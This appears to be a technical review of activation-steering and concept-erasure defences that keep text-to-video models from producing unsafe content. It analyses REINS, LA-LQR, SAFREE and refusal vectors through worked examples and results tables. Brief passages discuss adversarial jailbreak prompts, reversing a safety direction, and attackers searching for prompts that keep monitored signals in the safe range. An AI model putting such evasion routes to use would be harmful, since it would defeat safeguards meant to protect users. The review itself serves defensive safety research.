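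With two labels, supervised PCA therefore gives the same direction as Activation Addition, a simpler method that just subtracts one average from the other.

For example, suppose two safe videos have the vectors (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two unsafe ones have (0, −2) and (2, 0). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, −1). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the score is 2 × 1² × 25 = 50. If a later layer doubles every number, the score rises to 200, even though the groups overlap as much as before.

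The difference between the safe and unsafe averages includes everything that differs between the two groups, not only what makes a video unsafe. If the unsafe videos show more people, the direction will partly point away from people. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) reduces this problem for image generators by using pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that are otherwise very similar in meaning.

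### Does safety information increase with depth?

Kundu and colleagues report that the score rises steadily with depth and conclude that safety information accumulates from layer to layer. But the score could rise simply because the activations grow. The appendix describes centring the hidden states but not correcting for their size, and *Covariance Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2025) notes that this form of supervised PCA has no variance term.

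Such growth is common in language models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes it in transformers that normalise the input to each block and add the block's output to the hidden state. Video transformers have a similar structure, so their activations may well grow too.

A few channels (single entries of the hidden-state vector) could also dominate the score. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that in every layer of diffusion transformers, some channels have far larger values than the rest. These values depend mainly on the denoising step and hardly on the text, so they may differ little between safe and unsafe videos. However, a 1% difference in a channel with a value of 1,000 adds as much to the squared distance as a difference of 1 in each of 100 ordinary channels.

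Measurements that don't depend on activation size show a different pattern. *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each layer of a video model groups videos in the same way as a language model groups their captions. In Wan2.2, the agreement peaked at about a quarter of the network's depth. In Google's Veo 3, classifiers of human actions worked best at about 70–80% of the depth and did much worse in the deepest layers. King and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard meaning to reconstruct detail. *Diff-Feat* (2025) also found that image classification from diffusion transformers works best with intermediate layers.

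These studies measured general content, so safety information could follow a different pattern. In the closest comparison, a streaming model derived from Wan2.1, three blocks in the first half of the network predicted harmful content almost equally well. Training a linear safety classifier on each layer and testing it on new videos would show whether the rise is real.

### Where the 68% comes from

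Kundu and colleagues also report that a single direction captures about 68% of the safety-relevant variance. With two labels, there is only one direction, so it would have to capture 100%.

This is probably because REINS used more than two labels. According to the appendix, the classifier gives each video 13 scores with SafeSora or 7 with SafeWatch-Bench, one for each category of harm and one for "safe". REINS adds the six leading components together, weighted by their eigenvalues. The 68% is probably the first component's share. If so, it measures how much the categories have in common, not how well one vector captures the difference between safe and unsafe.

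The main text describes using only the first component and a direction averaged over the early steps, while the appendix describes a sum of six components and a separate direction for each step. One phrase in the appendix refers to a single "safe" score, which would give one component and bring the figure back to 100%.

The sign of each component is also arbitrary, so the sum of six can depend on which signs the software returns. The effect should be small here. If the first component has 68% of the total weight, its cosine similarity with the sum is at least 0.90, whatever the other signs are.

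### Adding the direction and restoring the norms

During only the first half of the denoising steps, REINS adds the direction $\delta$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the hidden state of every video token at the chosen block.

REINS makes the same change in both runs of classifier-free guidance, the one with the prompt and the one without it. If the change shifts both predictions by $e$, the guided prediction also shifts by $e$, because the difference between them stays the same. If REINS steered only the run with the prompt, a guidance scale of 5 would multiply the shift by five.

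Adding a large vector caused oversaturated colours, so REINS then rescales each channel. It calculates the channel's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens) before and after the change, and restores the original norm. This invented example has two tokens and a norm of 5 in each case.

| Original values | Amount added | After adding | After restoring the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
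| 3, 4 | 1 | 4, 5 | 3.1, 3.9 |
| −3, 4 | 1 | −2, 5 | −1.9, 4.6 |
| −3, 4 | 100 | 97, 104 | 3.4, 3.7 |

In the first row, the channel has similar values at both tokens, and rescaling almost cancels the change. In the second row, the values differ more and the average moves from 0.5 to about 1.4. In the third row, where steering is very strong, the norm is still 5 but the two tokens have become nearly identical. If this happened in many channels, the model would lose most of the information about how parts of the picture differ, which may be one way strong steering produces blank or single-colour videos.

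The strength needed varies between models, from 5 for Wan2.1-1.3B to 410 for the image-to-video version of CogVideoX-5B. Kundu and colleagues estimate it by dividing the length of the averaged hidden state by its cosine similarity to the safety direction, then raising the result to the power of 1.3. Doubling that ratio makes the recommended strength about 2.5 times as large. The rule gives only a rough starting value. The paper also lists Allegro's strength as 3 in one place and 30 in another.

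### The layer sweep

To find the best layer, Kundu and colleagues steered one layer at a time with a fixed strength. They measured the safety rate (the share of videos the classifier labelled safe), visual quality and motion quality.

Steering in early layers had little effect. Steering near the middle of the network raised the safety rate substantially while keeping quality close to that of the unsteered model. In late layers, the safety rate reached 1.0, but only because the videos had collapsed, so choosing a layer by safety rate alone would have led to the wrong choice. The range of useful layers was the same for the classifiers trained on SafeSora and SafeWatch-Bench.

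The appendix lists the layer used for each of the nine models in the main experiments, and it is always exactly halfway through the network: 15 of 30, 21 of 42, 14 of 28, 24 of 48 or 16 of 32. The team used the middle layer as a default and searched further "where necessary". The results therefore show that half depth is a workable choice, but don't establish that it is the best one for each model.

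### Why the middle might work best

Kundu and colleagues explain the result as a compromise. Early layers have not yet combined the prompt and the video into features related to safety. Late layers contain the most safety information, but too few blocks follow them for a change there to influence the generated video.

The second half of this explanation doesn't fit the results well. If late steering had too little influence, the videos should have stayed much the same, yet they collapsed. A better explanation may be that a late change goes almost directly into the network's prediction, with few blocks left to turn it into a coherent scene. This is hard to judge because the steering strength was fixed, and weaker steering in the late layers might have redirected the video without making it collapse. Testing several strengths at each layer would show whether the collapse came from the choice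 of layer or from steering too strongly.

Another possible explanation for the weak response of early layers is that later layers repair the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) found signs of this in language models, where the effect of steering one layer disappeared within a few layers, but the effect of steering a range of layers lasted to the output. Early blocks in a video model might therefore contain safety information even if changing one of them achieves little. Steering several early blocks together would test this. Insufficient steering strength is a less likely cause, because a fixed strength is relatively larger in early layers if activations grow with depth.

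*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also supports the point that the layer where a concept is easiest to detect need not be the best one to steer. It studied emotions in three language models that process images and sound as well as text. The layers where a linear classifier best recognised the emotion ranged from 29% to 100% of the network's depth, while the best layers for steering all lay between 48% and 74%.

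They also compared each steering vector with a random vector of the same size. In their main model, steering towards joy at the most readable layer raised the measured joy by 0.02, the same as a random vector. Steering four middle and late layers together raised it by 0.55. The paper describes this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares one layer with four. The one middle layer they tested alone raised joy by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the most readable layer. Kundu and colleagues report no test with random vectors, so their results don't show how much of the gain in safety comes from the direction and how much from disturbing the model.

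The relationship between classifier accuracy and the benefit of steering varies between models. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared the two in speech recognition models. For one combination of model and attribute, they had essentially no correlation, and the classifier was most accurate at layer 9 while steering worked best at layer 23. For another combination, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the classifier and 12 for steering.

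The closest comparison on safety comes from an image transformer, FLUX.1. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the share of unsafe images from 24.7% to 18.9% by steering in the blocks that keep separate parameters for text and image. The same method reduced the share only to 24.4% in the later blocks, which treat text and image as one sequence. They call the more effective blocks the middle because they count the text encoder as the beginning, but those blocks come first within the transformer. The result therefore supports avoiding late blocks more than it supports steering at half depth.

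Wang and colleagues swapped hidden states between video generations in their study of visual puzzles. Certain middle layers, such as layer 21 in their example, strongly influenced the solution. This is direct evidence that middle layers can determine content, though the task was unrelated to safety.

### Results on nine models

The table gives the safety rate without and with REINS, followed by the steered videos' win rates against the originals for visual and motion quality, as judged by a reward model. A win rate of 50 means that neither has an advantage.

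| Model | SafeSora: safety rate | SafeSora: visual / motion | SafeWatch-Bench: safety rate | SafeWatch-Bench: visual / motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.56 → 0.92 | 62.0 / 56.5 | 0.29 → 0.54 | 76.0 / 75.5 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.45 → 0.60 | 54.0 / 52.0 | 0.30 → 0.39 | 56.0 / 42.0 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 51.5 / 80.0 | 0.24 → 0.44 | 46.5 / 79.0 |
| Mochi 1 | 0.41 → 0.62 | 49.0 / 52.5 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 55.5 / 48.0 |
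| Allegro | 0.51 → 0.65 | 25.5 / 38.5 | 0.32 → 0.43 | 45.5 / 77.0 |
| LTX-Video | 0.75 → 0.99 | 62.5 / 67.0 | 0.46 → 0.74 | 36.0 / 64.5 |
| CogVideoX-5B, from image | 0.47 → 0.70 | 20.0 / 25.0 | 0.08 → 0.30 | 59.0 / 53.0 |
| LTX-Video, from image | 0.50 → 0.77 | 12.0 / 50.0 | 0.06 → 0.58 | 38.0 / 64.0 |
| Wan2.2-5B, from image | 0.44 → 0.65 | 13.0 / 21.0 | 0.03 → 0.18 | 14.0 / 54.5 |
| Mean | 0.51 → 0.74 | 38.9 / 49.2 | 0.25 → 0.46 | 47.4 / 61.9 |

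REINS improved safety for every model on both benchmarks. It cut the share of unsafe videos by almost half on SafeSora and by a little over a quarter on SafeWatch-Bench. More than half of the SafeWatch-Bench videos were still unsafe, so REINS would not be enough by itself for a public service.

Kundu and colleagues' claim that quality is preserved holds mainly for videos made from text alone. The six text-to-video models have an average visual win rate of 51 on SafeSora and 53 on SafeWatch-Bench, while the three models that start from an image average only 15 and 37. The starting image may fix so much of the scene that steering away from it makes the rest of the video inconsistent.

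Steered videos often beat the originals on motion, with win rates of about 80% for Wan2.1. The team attributes this to the original videos, which often moved incoherently when they followed the SafeWatch-Bench prompts. The reward model comes from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), which warns that the model can keep giving high scores to videos that people find much worse. The model also rates how well a video matches its prompt, but the REINS paper doesn't report that rating. It would be most informative on harmless prompts, because deliberately changing the subject would lower the match on unsafe ones.

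The paper has no separate results for harmless prompts. This gap is important because REINS applies the same vector to every prompt. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that this kind of steering often reduces the quality of harmless images. Their method steers only when a layer's activations resemble those of unsafe examples, and REINS could include a similar check.

### Adversarial prompts on Wan2.1

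Kundu and colleagues also tested Wan2.1-1.3B with 500 adversarial prompts from *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023), an attack designed for image generators. They kept the safety direction from the SafeSora calibration. For comparison, they also tested a prompt filter and a version of steering that changes the latent instead of the hidden states.

| Defence | Safety rate, ordinary prompts | Safety rate, adversarial prompts | Visual win rate, ordinary / adversarial |
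|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| Latent steering | 0.49 | 0.50 | 12.5 / 15.6 |
| Prompt filter | 0.67 | 0.61 | 38.5 / 35.0 |
| REINS | 0.72 | 0.79 | 51.5 / 56.5 |

REINS removed 64% of the unsafe videos generated from adversarial prompts, compared with 42% of those from ordinary prompts. Steering inside the network evidently still works against this attack's prompts.

REINS's larger gain on the adversarial prompts may have more to do with their subject than their wording. These prompts all ask for sexual content, while the SafeSora prompts cover 12 kinds of harm. If nudity is easier to steer away from than other harms, such as misinformation, REINS would do better on the adversarial prompts even if the attack had no effect. The attack's dataset contains the plain request behind each adversarial prompt, so running REINS on both versions would separate the two explanations.

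Under attack, the safety rate fell from 0.67 to 0.61 with the prompt filter and from 0.52 to 0.42 without it. The filter therefore raised safety by 0.19 on adversarial prompts, compared with 0.15 on ordinary ones, so the paper's claim that it "collapses" under attack is wrong.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* was also a poor choice of filter. According to its model card, it flags attempts to override a language model's instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. A request for a violent video contains no such attempt. The test counted blocked prompts as safe, so blocking about a third of all prompts at random would have given almost the same safety rates. A filter trained to recognise harmful content would be a fairer comparison.

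None of these prompts came from an attacker trying to get past REINS, so its resistance to repeated attempts is unknown. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the steering out, and Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the direction could make a model less safe. REINS is therefore more useful for protecting a model that a company runs for its customers than one whose weights anyone can download.

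### Why latent steering failed

For the latent version, the team calculated a separate direction for each step from the same 500 videos and added it to the latent after that step. At strengths up to 5, the videos looked unchanged. At 25 and above, they collapsed into noise or a single colour. The results in the table use a strength of 10, at which some videos remained coherent but safety did not reliably improve.

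Kundu and colleagues conclude that safety has no linear structure in the latent. This is compatible with classifiers that detect unsafe content in latents or, as in Latent Variable Defense, in previews decoded from them, because a classifier can recognise content even if no single direction removes it from every video.

One reason is that a weapon may appear on the left of one video and on the right of another. A classifier can learn to detect it anywhere, but an average taken separately at each position mixes these cases together. REINS avoids this by averaging the hidden states over all tokens and adding the same vector to every token.

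Two groups can also be easy to tell apart and still have the same average. Chrabąszcz and colleagues illustrate this with one group of points in a horizontal oval and another in a vertical oval around the same centre. The difference between the averages is zero, so it gives no direction for steering, though a flexible classifier could use position to tell which group many of the points belong to.

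The amount of data may matter just as much. At the settings listed for Wan2.1, the latent contains 16 × 9 × 60 × 104 = 898,560 numbers. In the early steps these are mostly random noise with a standard deviation of about 1. With roughly 250 safe and 250 unsafe videos, chance alone gives the difference between the averages a length of about

$$\sqrt{898{,}560\times\left(\tfrac{1}{250}+\tfrac{1}{250}\right)}\approx 85$$

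If the true difference were 0.05 for every number, its length would be 47, and about three quarters of the squared length of the measured direction would be noise. But REINS first averages each video's hidden states over 14,040 tokens and 25 steps, which removes much of the randomness.

In *PolyJuice Makes It Real*, Dehdashtian, Morshed and colleagues (2025) successfully steered the latents of image generators for another purpose, using directions from 40,000 labelled images. The failure on video may therefore come partly from having only 500 examples. The linear classifier for the streaming model also worked fairly well on finished latents, which suggests that latents have some useful linear structure despite this failure.

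The size of the push helps explain the sudden collapse. A latent of pure noise has a length of about 948. A strength of 5 adds at most 125 to it over 25 steps, and the network may remove part of that as noise. A strength of 25 can add up to 625, about two thirds of the latent's length, in a pattern that probably looks nothing like a video.

Classifier guidance calculates a direction for each video instead of using one direction for all videos. It computes how the video's current latent would have to change for a classifier to score it as safer, so the direction can depend on where the unsafe content is. This requires an extra gradient calculation at every guided step, whereas REINS only adds a stored vector and rescales the result.

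## LA-LQR: following a text change from layer to layer

REINS, the method from Kundu and colleagues, adds the same vector at one block for every prompt, even when the video is already safe. LA-LQR (Latent Activation Linear-Quadratic Regulator) measures how strongly a concept is present at every block and denoising step, and adjusts the text vectors. It bases the size of each adjustment on that measurement and on an estimate of how the adjustment will spread through the rest of the network (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*).

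### Generation as a chain of transitions

Hong and colleagues treat generation as a dynamical system, a state that changes by known rules from one moment to the next. The state is the hidden states of all the video tokens. Each pass through a block is one transition, and so is the sampler's update of the latent at the end of each denoising step. They tested versions of Wan2.1-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5 that need only four denoising steps. Wan has 40 blocks, so a generation takes 4 × (40 + 1) = 164 transitions.

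A text change enters this chain through cross-attention. Adding a vector to the text at block 10 changes the keys and values there, so the video tokens receive different information. Block 11 then computes different queries from the changed hidden states. The text vectors also keep the change, so block 11 and all later blocks receive the altered text. After the last block, the sampler moves the latent in a slightly different direction, and the next denoising step starts from a different latent.

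LA-LQR can also change the video tokens directly. But when Hong and colleagues steered videos towards the colour red, changing the video tokens caused oversteering and visual artefacts more easily than changing the text tokens did. In their main tests, they therefore changed only the text tokens, adding the same vector to each one.

This description fits Wan, which has separate cross-attention layers. HunyuanVideo-1.5 has 54 "double" blocks, which use joint attention in the original HunyuanVideo. The paper doesn't explain how the text correction works in HunyuanVideo-1.5.

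### A price on every push

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard control engineering method for bringing a state towards a target while keeping the pushes small. "Linear" means that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the push, and "quadratic" means that the method minimises a quantity based on the squares of the distance from the target and the size of the pushes.

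Suppose a single number is at distance $x$ from its target. At each transition the distance becomes $ax + u$, where $a$ describes what happens without a push and $u$ is the push. The total cost is the sum of all the squared distances plus $r$ times the sum of the squared pushes, so $r$ is the price of pushing. The best push is $u=-Kx$. LQR finds $K$ by working backwards from the end, starting with $S=1$:

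$$K=\frac{aS}{S+r},\qquad S_{\text{earlier}}=1+\frac{a^2\,r\,S}{S+r}$$

With two pushes, $a=1$ and $r=1$, the last push has $K = 1/2$. The earlier $S$ is then 1.5, which gives $K = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6$ for the first push. From a starting distance of 10, the pushes have these sizes:

| Situation | First push | Distance left | Second push | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance stays the same without a push, price 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
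| Distance stays the same without a push, price 4 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Distance halves without a push, price 1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pushes in the last row are much smaller because the calculation accounts for the distance shrinking anyway. The method also adjusts later pushes when the distance differs from what was expected. If the distance after the first push in the top row is 5 instead of 4, the second push becomes 2.5 instead of 2, whereas a fixed schedule would keep it at 2.

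### From 88 million numbers to 64

To use LQR on a video model, Hong and colleagues need the equivalent of $a$ for every transition. For a state with many numbers, this is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. A single Wan2.1-14B activation for a 41-frame clip at 480p has 11 × 30 × 52 × 5,120 = 87,859,200 numbers, so each transition's Jacobian would have 87,859,200², or about 7.7 quadrillion, entries. At four bytes per entry, it would take up over 30 petabytes.

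LA-LQR follows only the part of the activation related to the concept. Hong and colleagues write 20 pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's. A singular value decomposition then finds the 64 directions that best account for these differences. LA-LQR represents each activation by its 64 coordinates along those directions. "Latent" in the method's name refers to these coordinates, not to the compressed video.

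The Jacobian shrinks to 64 × 64, or 4,096 entries. Hong and colleagues never build the full Jacobian, because automatic differentiation can calculate the effect of changes in selected directions without it. A second matrix, with 64 × 5,120 entries, describes how changing the text vectors affects the 64 numbers.

The directions still need a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, one set of 64 takes about 11 gigabytes. Wan's blocks form three groups, and each group has its own set at each of the four steps, so a single concept needs about 135 gigabytes. Hong and colleagues list storage among the method's limitations.

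### The target

The average difference between harmless and unsafe prompts, expressed in the 64 numbers, gives a vector $e$. Its direction $v$ points towards the harmless side. The strength of the harmless side in an activation $z$ is $v^\top z$, and the target is $\lambda\lVert e\rVert$, where $\lambda$ is a setting. The correction to the text is

$$u = \left(\lambda\lVert e\rVert - v^{\top}z\right)K\,v$$

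If the activation is already at the target, the correction is zero.

This target is flawed because $\lVert e\rVert$ is the distance between the two groups, not the position of the harmless one. If unsafe prompts average 0 and harmless prompts average 4, the target with $\lambda=1$ is 4, as intended. If the averages are 8 and 12, the distance is still 4, so the controller would push every activation down to 4, past the unsafe group. Adding the unsafe average to the target would fix this. The safety results suggest the pushes were mostly in the right direction, perhaps because Hong and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$, which ranges from 1 to 5 across their tests.

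According to the equations, each correction stays in the text vectors in later blocks, but the linear model used for planning counts only its effect in the next transition. Later measurements can partly make up for this, because the controller corrects in the opposite direction if the strength overshoots.

### How well the simplified model holds up

Hong and colleagues report that the 64 directions capture a large portion of the squared differences for most combinations of layer and step. They show this only for pornography and give no numbers in the text. Part of the result follows from the set-up, because a group of 14 blocks and 20 prompt pairs yields 280 difference vectors, and 64 directions would capture about 23% even if the differences were all unrelated and equally large. The check also uses the same pairs that determined the directions, so the directions would probably fit new prompts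 less well.

Hong and colleagues then compared the reduced Jacobians from 20 prompts at layers 5, 25 and 35. These Jacobians differed much less from prompt to prompt than random matrices do, so the team calculates them once and reuses them for new prompts.

This comparison can make Jacobians look similar even when the blocks' own contributions are unrelated. A transformer block adds its output to its input, so every Jacobian within a group of blocks contains the same identity matrix. A 64 × 64 identity matrix has a norm of 8. If the block's own contribution had a norm of 2 and were unrelated between two prompts, the normalised difference would be only about 0.34, compared with about 1.41 for random matrices. Subtracting the identity first would show how much of the similarity comes from the block itself.

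The paper gives no error for the linear prediction on video models. The nearest measurement comes from robot controllers built on video generators. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) pushed activations in random directions and compared the next layer's actual activation with the linear prediction. The cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths both stayed close to 1. But both vectors include the activation that would have occurred without the push, which raises the similarity when the push is small. For example, if a push moves an activation of length 100 by 5 in a perpendicular direction, a prediction of no change still has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the actual activation.

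The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compares the dominant directions of Jacobians from different prompts in Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where it was around 0.5 for prompts about the same subject. If video models follow the same pattern, reused Jacobians would be least accurate around the depth where REINS steers.

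### Safety results

Hong and colleagues tested Wan on five categories of T2VSafetyBench and HunyuanVideo-1.5 on five categories of SafeSora, with GPT-4o as the judge. They compared LA-LQR with SAFREE, a method that edits the model's weights using a refusal vector, and a text-steering method in which a language model picks the tokens to change. The table gives the percentage of unsafe videos.

| Category | No defence | SAFREE | Weight edit | Token steering | LA-LQR |
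|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wan2.1-14B** | | | | | |
| Copyright | 71.0 | 51.5 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 37.0 |
| Pornography | 50.0 | 36.5 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Gore | 42.0 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 31.0 | 14.0 |
| Public figures | 10.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Sequential action | 10.9 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| Mean | 36.9 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 31.9 | 14.2 |
| **HunyuanVideo-1.5** | | | | | |
| Violence | 32.0 | 30.7 | 32.5 | 33.7 | 22.2 |
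| Terrorism | 32.0 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Racism | 12.5 | 13.3 | 24.4 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| Sexual | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| Animal abuse | 37.0 | 29.6 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 14.8 |
| Mean | 31.5 | 28.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 12.2 |

LA-LQR had the lowest rate in every category except terrorism. The paper reports its mean on Wan as 14.6%, but the five rows average 14.2%. The gains for pornography and gore are large and are based on about 200 videos each. The gain for sequential action means little, because the percentages correspond to a drop from 6 unsafe videos out of 55 to 4.

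The HunyuanVideo comparison is less reliable. Most of its categories are small, and the margins of error imply that the methods did not all run on the same number of prompts. For racism, the margins are consistent with 24 videos when no defence was used and 45 for each of the three competing methods.

Each category of harm has its own prompt pairs, so LA-LQR's controller was effectively set up in advance for the kind of harm it would face. A public service would lack that advantage. Skifstad and colleagues say that their language-model version can follow several concepts at once, but the video paper has no such test. On Wan, the control settings also vary by category, and the paper doesn't mention separate prompts for choosing them.

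### Prompt fidelity and quality

Hong and colleagues measure fidelity by having GPT-4o describe the steered and original videos, then comparing the descriptions with a text-embedding model. LA-LQR had the lowest average similarity of the four methods on both models: 0.61 on Wan, where the others scored 0.67 to 0.83, and 0.65 on HunyuanVideo, where they scored 0.71 to 0.74. The researchers attribute LA-LQR's lower scores to the removal of harmful content. This is reasonable, since the weight edit scored 0.83 on Wan but left nearly all the unsafe videos unsafe. But the score doesn't distinguish necessary changes from unnecessary ones, so it doesn't support the claim that LA-LQR preserves prompt fidelity.

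A comparison is more informative when the methods changed the videos by a similar amount. For copyright, SAFREE and LA-LQR both had a similarity score of 0.67, but LA-LQR left 37.0% of the videos unsafe, compared with 51.5% for SAFREE. For gore, LA-LQR's similarity score fell to 0.41, so its low rate of unsafe videos came with a much larger change of scene.

Subject consistency rose slightly, from 0.964 to 0.971 on Wan and from 0.949 to 0.967 on HunyuanVideo. Less movement can raise this score, and in the animal abuse category the share of videos with large movements dropped from 96% to 59%. In most categories, however, movement increased or stayed the same. The quality tables cover only consistency and motion, not how good the individual frames look.

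All these scores come from prompts in harm categories. A controller that stops pushing once it reaches the target should disturb harmless videos less than a fixed vector does, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

### What feedback adds to a fixed vector

The robot study compares LA-LQR with a fixed vector in the same direction, which the video paper doesn't do. It tests both under three disturbances that make a robot fail at household tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts by one model, Cosmos-Policy, over 150 attempts per cell.

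| Disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Starting position of the gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Noise in the camera image | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |

Feedback did better in two rows and the fixed vector in one. Each gap is 9 or 10 points, with a standard error of more than 5, so no single row is decisive. However, the fixed vector was very sensitive to its strength. With image noise, its success rate fell from 67% at a strength of 0.1 to 33% at 0.15 and zero at 0.2. In the robot study, Hong and colleagues report no similar test of the feedback controller, which has several settings of its own.

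Feedback can't make up for a poor steering direction. On another robot model, LingBot-VA, activations from disturbed and undisturbed runs overlapped heavily, and feedback changed the success rates by only about three points in either direction. The fixed vector cut success under image noise from 59% to 38%. Across models and tasks, steering helped more where a flat boundary separated the two groups of activations well. This separation was tested on activations reduced to three dimensions, to avoid having more dimensions than examples.

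Skifstad and colleagues also tested a simpler controller that reacts to the same measured error but has no model of later layers, to separate the effect of feedback from that of looking ahead. On Llama-3-8B, 5.1% of the unsteered model's continuations were toxic. A fixed vector reduced this to 0.56%, simple feedback to 0.66% and LQR to 0.12%. The fixed vector also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 66% to 48%, while both feedback methods left it almost unchanged. In this case, feedback protected the model's other abilities, and looking ahead reduced toxicity further. Without the same comparison on video, it is unclear how much of LA-LQR's success comes from feedback, from looking ahead, or from making corrections at every block.

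*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes a related idea for image generators, in which the current state of the generation determines the correction. Its rationale is that a correction based on a single unsafe condition becomes less reliable when an image mixes harmful and harmless content.

### Openly unsafe pairs

The prompt pairs contrast openly unsafe requests with harmless ones. In the copyright examples, one prompt names a brand and the other describes a similar product without naming the brand. None of the published pairs contrasts evasive wording with plain wording, so the resulting direction represents a forbidden subject rather than an attack.

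The pairs also vary in how well they isolate that subject. The nudity examples differ by a single word, but some of the violence examples also change the lighting, the camera movement and what the people are doing. The direction for violence may therefore partly represent a move away from dark scenes and shaky cameras.

The Wan tests may have included some adversarial prompts, because Miao and colleagues used attack methods to create a minority of the T2VSafetyBench prompts. Hong and colleagues blame jailbreak prompts for the weak results of SAFREE and token steering, but they don't report how many such prompts they used or give separate results for them. They also warn that the linear model may become less accurate on prompts chosen by an attacker.

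Measuring at every step could still help against disguised requests. In the AEGIS experiments on Stable Diffusion, such requests began to resemble openly unsafe ones only in the middle denoising steps. A feedback controller could respond at that point, though it would have little time to do so on a four-step model. As with SafeCA, an attacker with the weights could also search for prompts that keep the measured signal in the safe range.

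## Erasing unsafe concepts, and testing the erasure with adversarial prompts

REINS and LA-LQR redirect a video while the model generates it. Concept erasure is more ambitious, because it aims to remove the model's ability or tendency to depict a chosen concept, such as nudity or a celebrity's face, without affecting anything else. Developers have tried to do this by changing the prompt's vectors, the model's weights or its activations. A good test of any such method is whether an adversarial prompt can bring the concept back.

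### Projecting a concept out of the prompt

SAFREE leaves the model unchanged and edits the text vectors. Ye and colleagues describe it as finding tokens close to the unsafe concept and removing their unsafe part by orthogonal projection. For example, if the unsafe direction is (1, 0) and a token has the vector (3, 4), the projection leaves (0, 4). The method needs no training, but a harmless word that shares part of the unsafe direction can lose some of its meaning.

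VideoEraser also projects the vectors of tokens that seem to trigger the concept. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a second stage, which pushes the noisy latent away from the concept during denoising and is meant to keep the change consistent across frames and steps.

Both methods leave the concept in the model's weights. Ye and colleagues argue that editing the prompt works less well on the long, detailed prompts that language models write for video generators.

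### Training against the concept

T2VUnlearning, the method from Ye and colleagues, turns classifier-free guidance around and uses it as a training target. For a noisy latent $x_t$ and a concept $c$, the target is

$$v_{\text{neg}} = v(x_t) - \eta\,\big(v(x_t, c) - v(x_t)\big)$$

If an entry of the prediction is 1.0 without the concept and 1.2 with it, a strength $\eta$ of 3 gives a target of 0.4. Training the model to match this target moves its predictions away from the concept, whereas ordinary guidance would exaggerate the concept. The training adjusts small adapter layers inserted after each attention layer. For HunyuanVideo, it takes about two hours on one graphics processor.

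A model trained to erase "beagle dog" using only the concept's name still generated one when the prompt added that the dog was running on a grassy lawn. Ye and colleagues therefore had a language model describe the concept in many detailed scenes. To avoid erasing other parts of those scenes, such as the lawn, they penalised changes outside the region that attends to the concept's words. For HunyuanVideo, they also trained the model to keep a related concept, such as "person" when erasing nudity. Removing these parts one at a time gave the following results on HunyuanVideo.

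| Version | Frames with nudity | Object class score |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 78.1% | 88.6 |
| Full method | 12.7% | 87.0 |
| Without detailed training prompts | 50.7% | 86.2 |
| Without the limit on where changes occur | 0.5% | 81.8 |
| Without the related concept | 8.4% | 68.4 |

The versions in the last two rows erase more nudity than the full method but damage harmless videos more.

Erasing objects affects other concepts more. On CogVideoX-2B, erasing one of ten object classes lowered a classifier's accuracy on that object from 78% to 8%, but accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78% to 54%.

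### Writing a refusal direction into the weights

Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, change the weights without any training. They write five pairs of prompts that differ only in the unsafe concept, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences. The result $r$ is the refusal vector. The method then removes the part of each activation that lies along $r$:

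$$\tilde{x} = x - \lambda\,\frac{r^{\top}x}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

With $\lambda=1$, this is the same projection as in the SAFREE example, applied inside the video model. Because the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the developers can replace $W$ with $W(I-\lambda rr^{\top}/\lVert r\rVert^2)$ and get the same effect with no extra computation per video. They make the change at layers 17 and 18, which worked best in their tests.

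On Open-Sora, the average share of unsafe videos across five T2VSafetyBench categories fell from 48.9% to 12.6%. NullSCE, which fine-tunes the model, left 25.5%, although that average lacks a figure for gore. On ZeroScope, an older model, the share of unsafe videos on SafeSora fell from 68.1% to 9.9%, compared with 43.1% for SAFREE. GPT-4o judged the videos.

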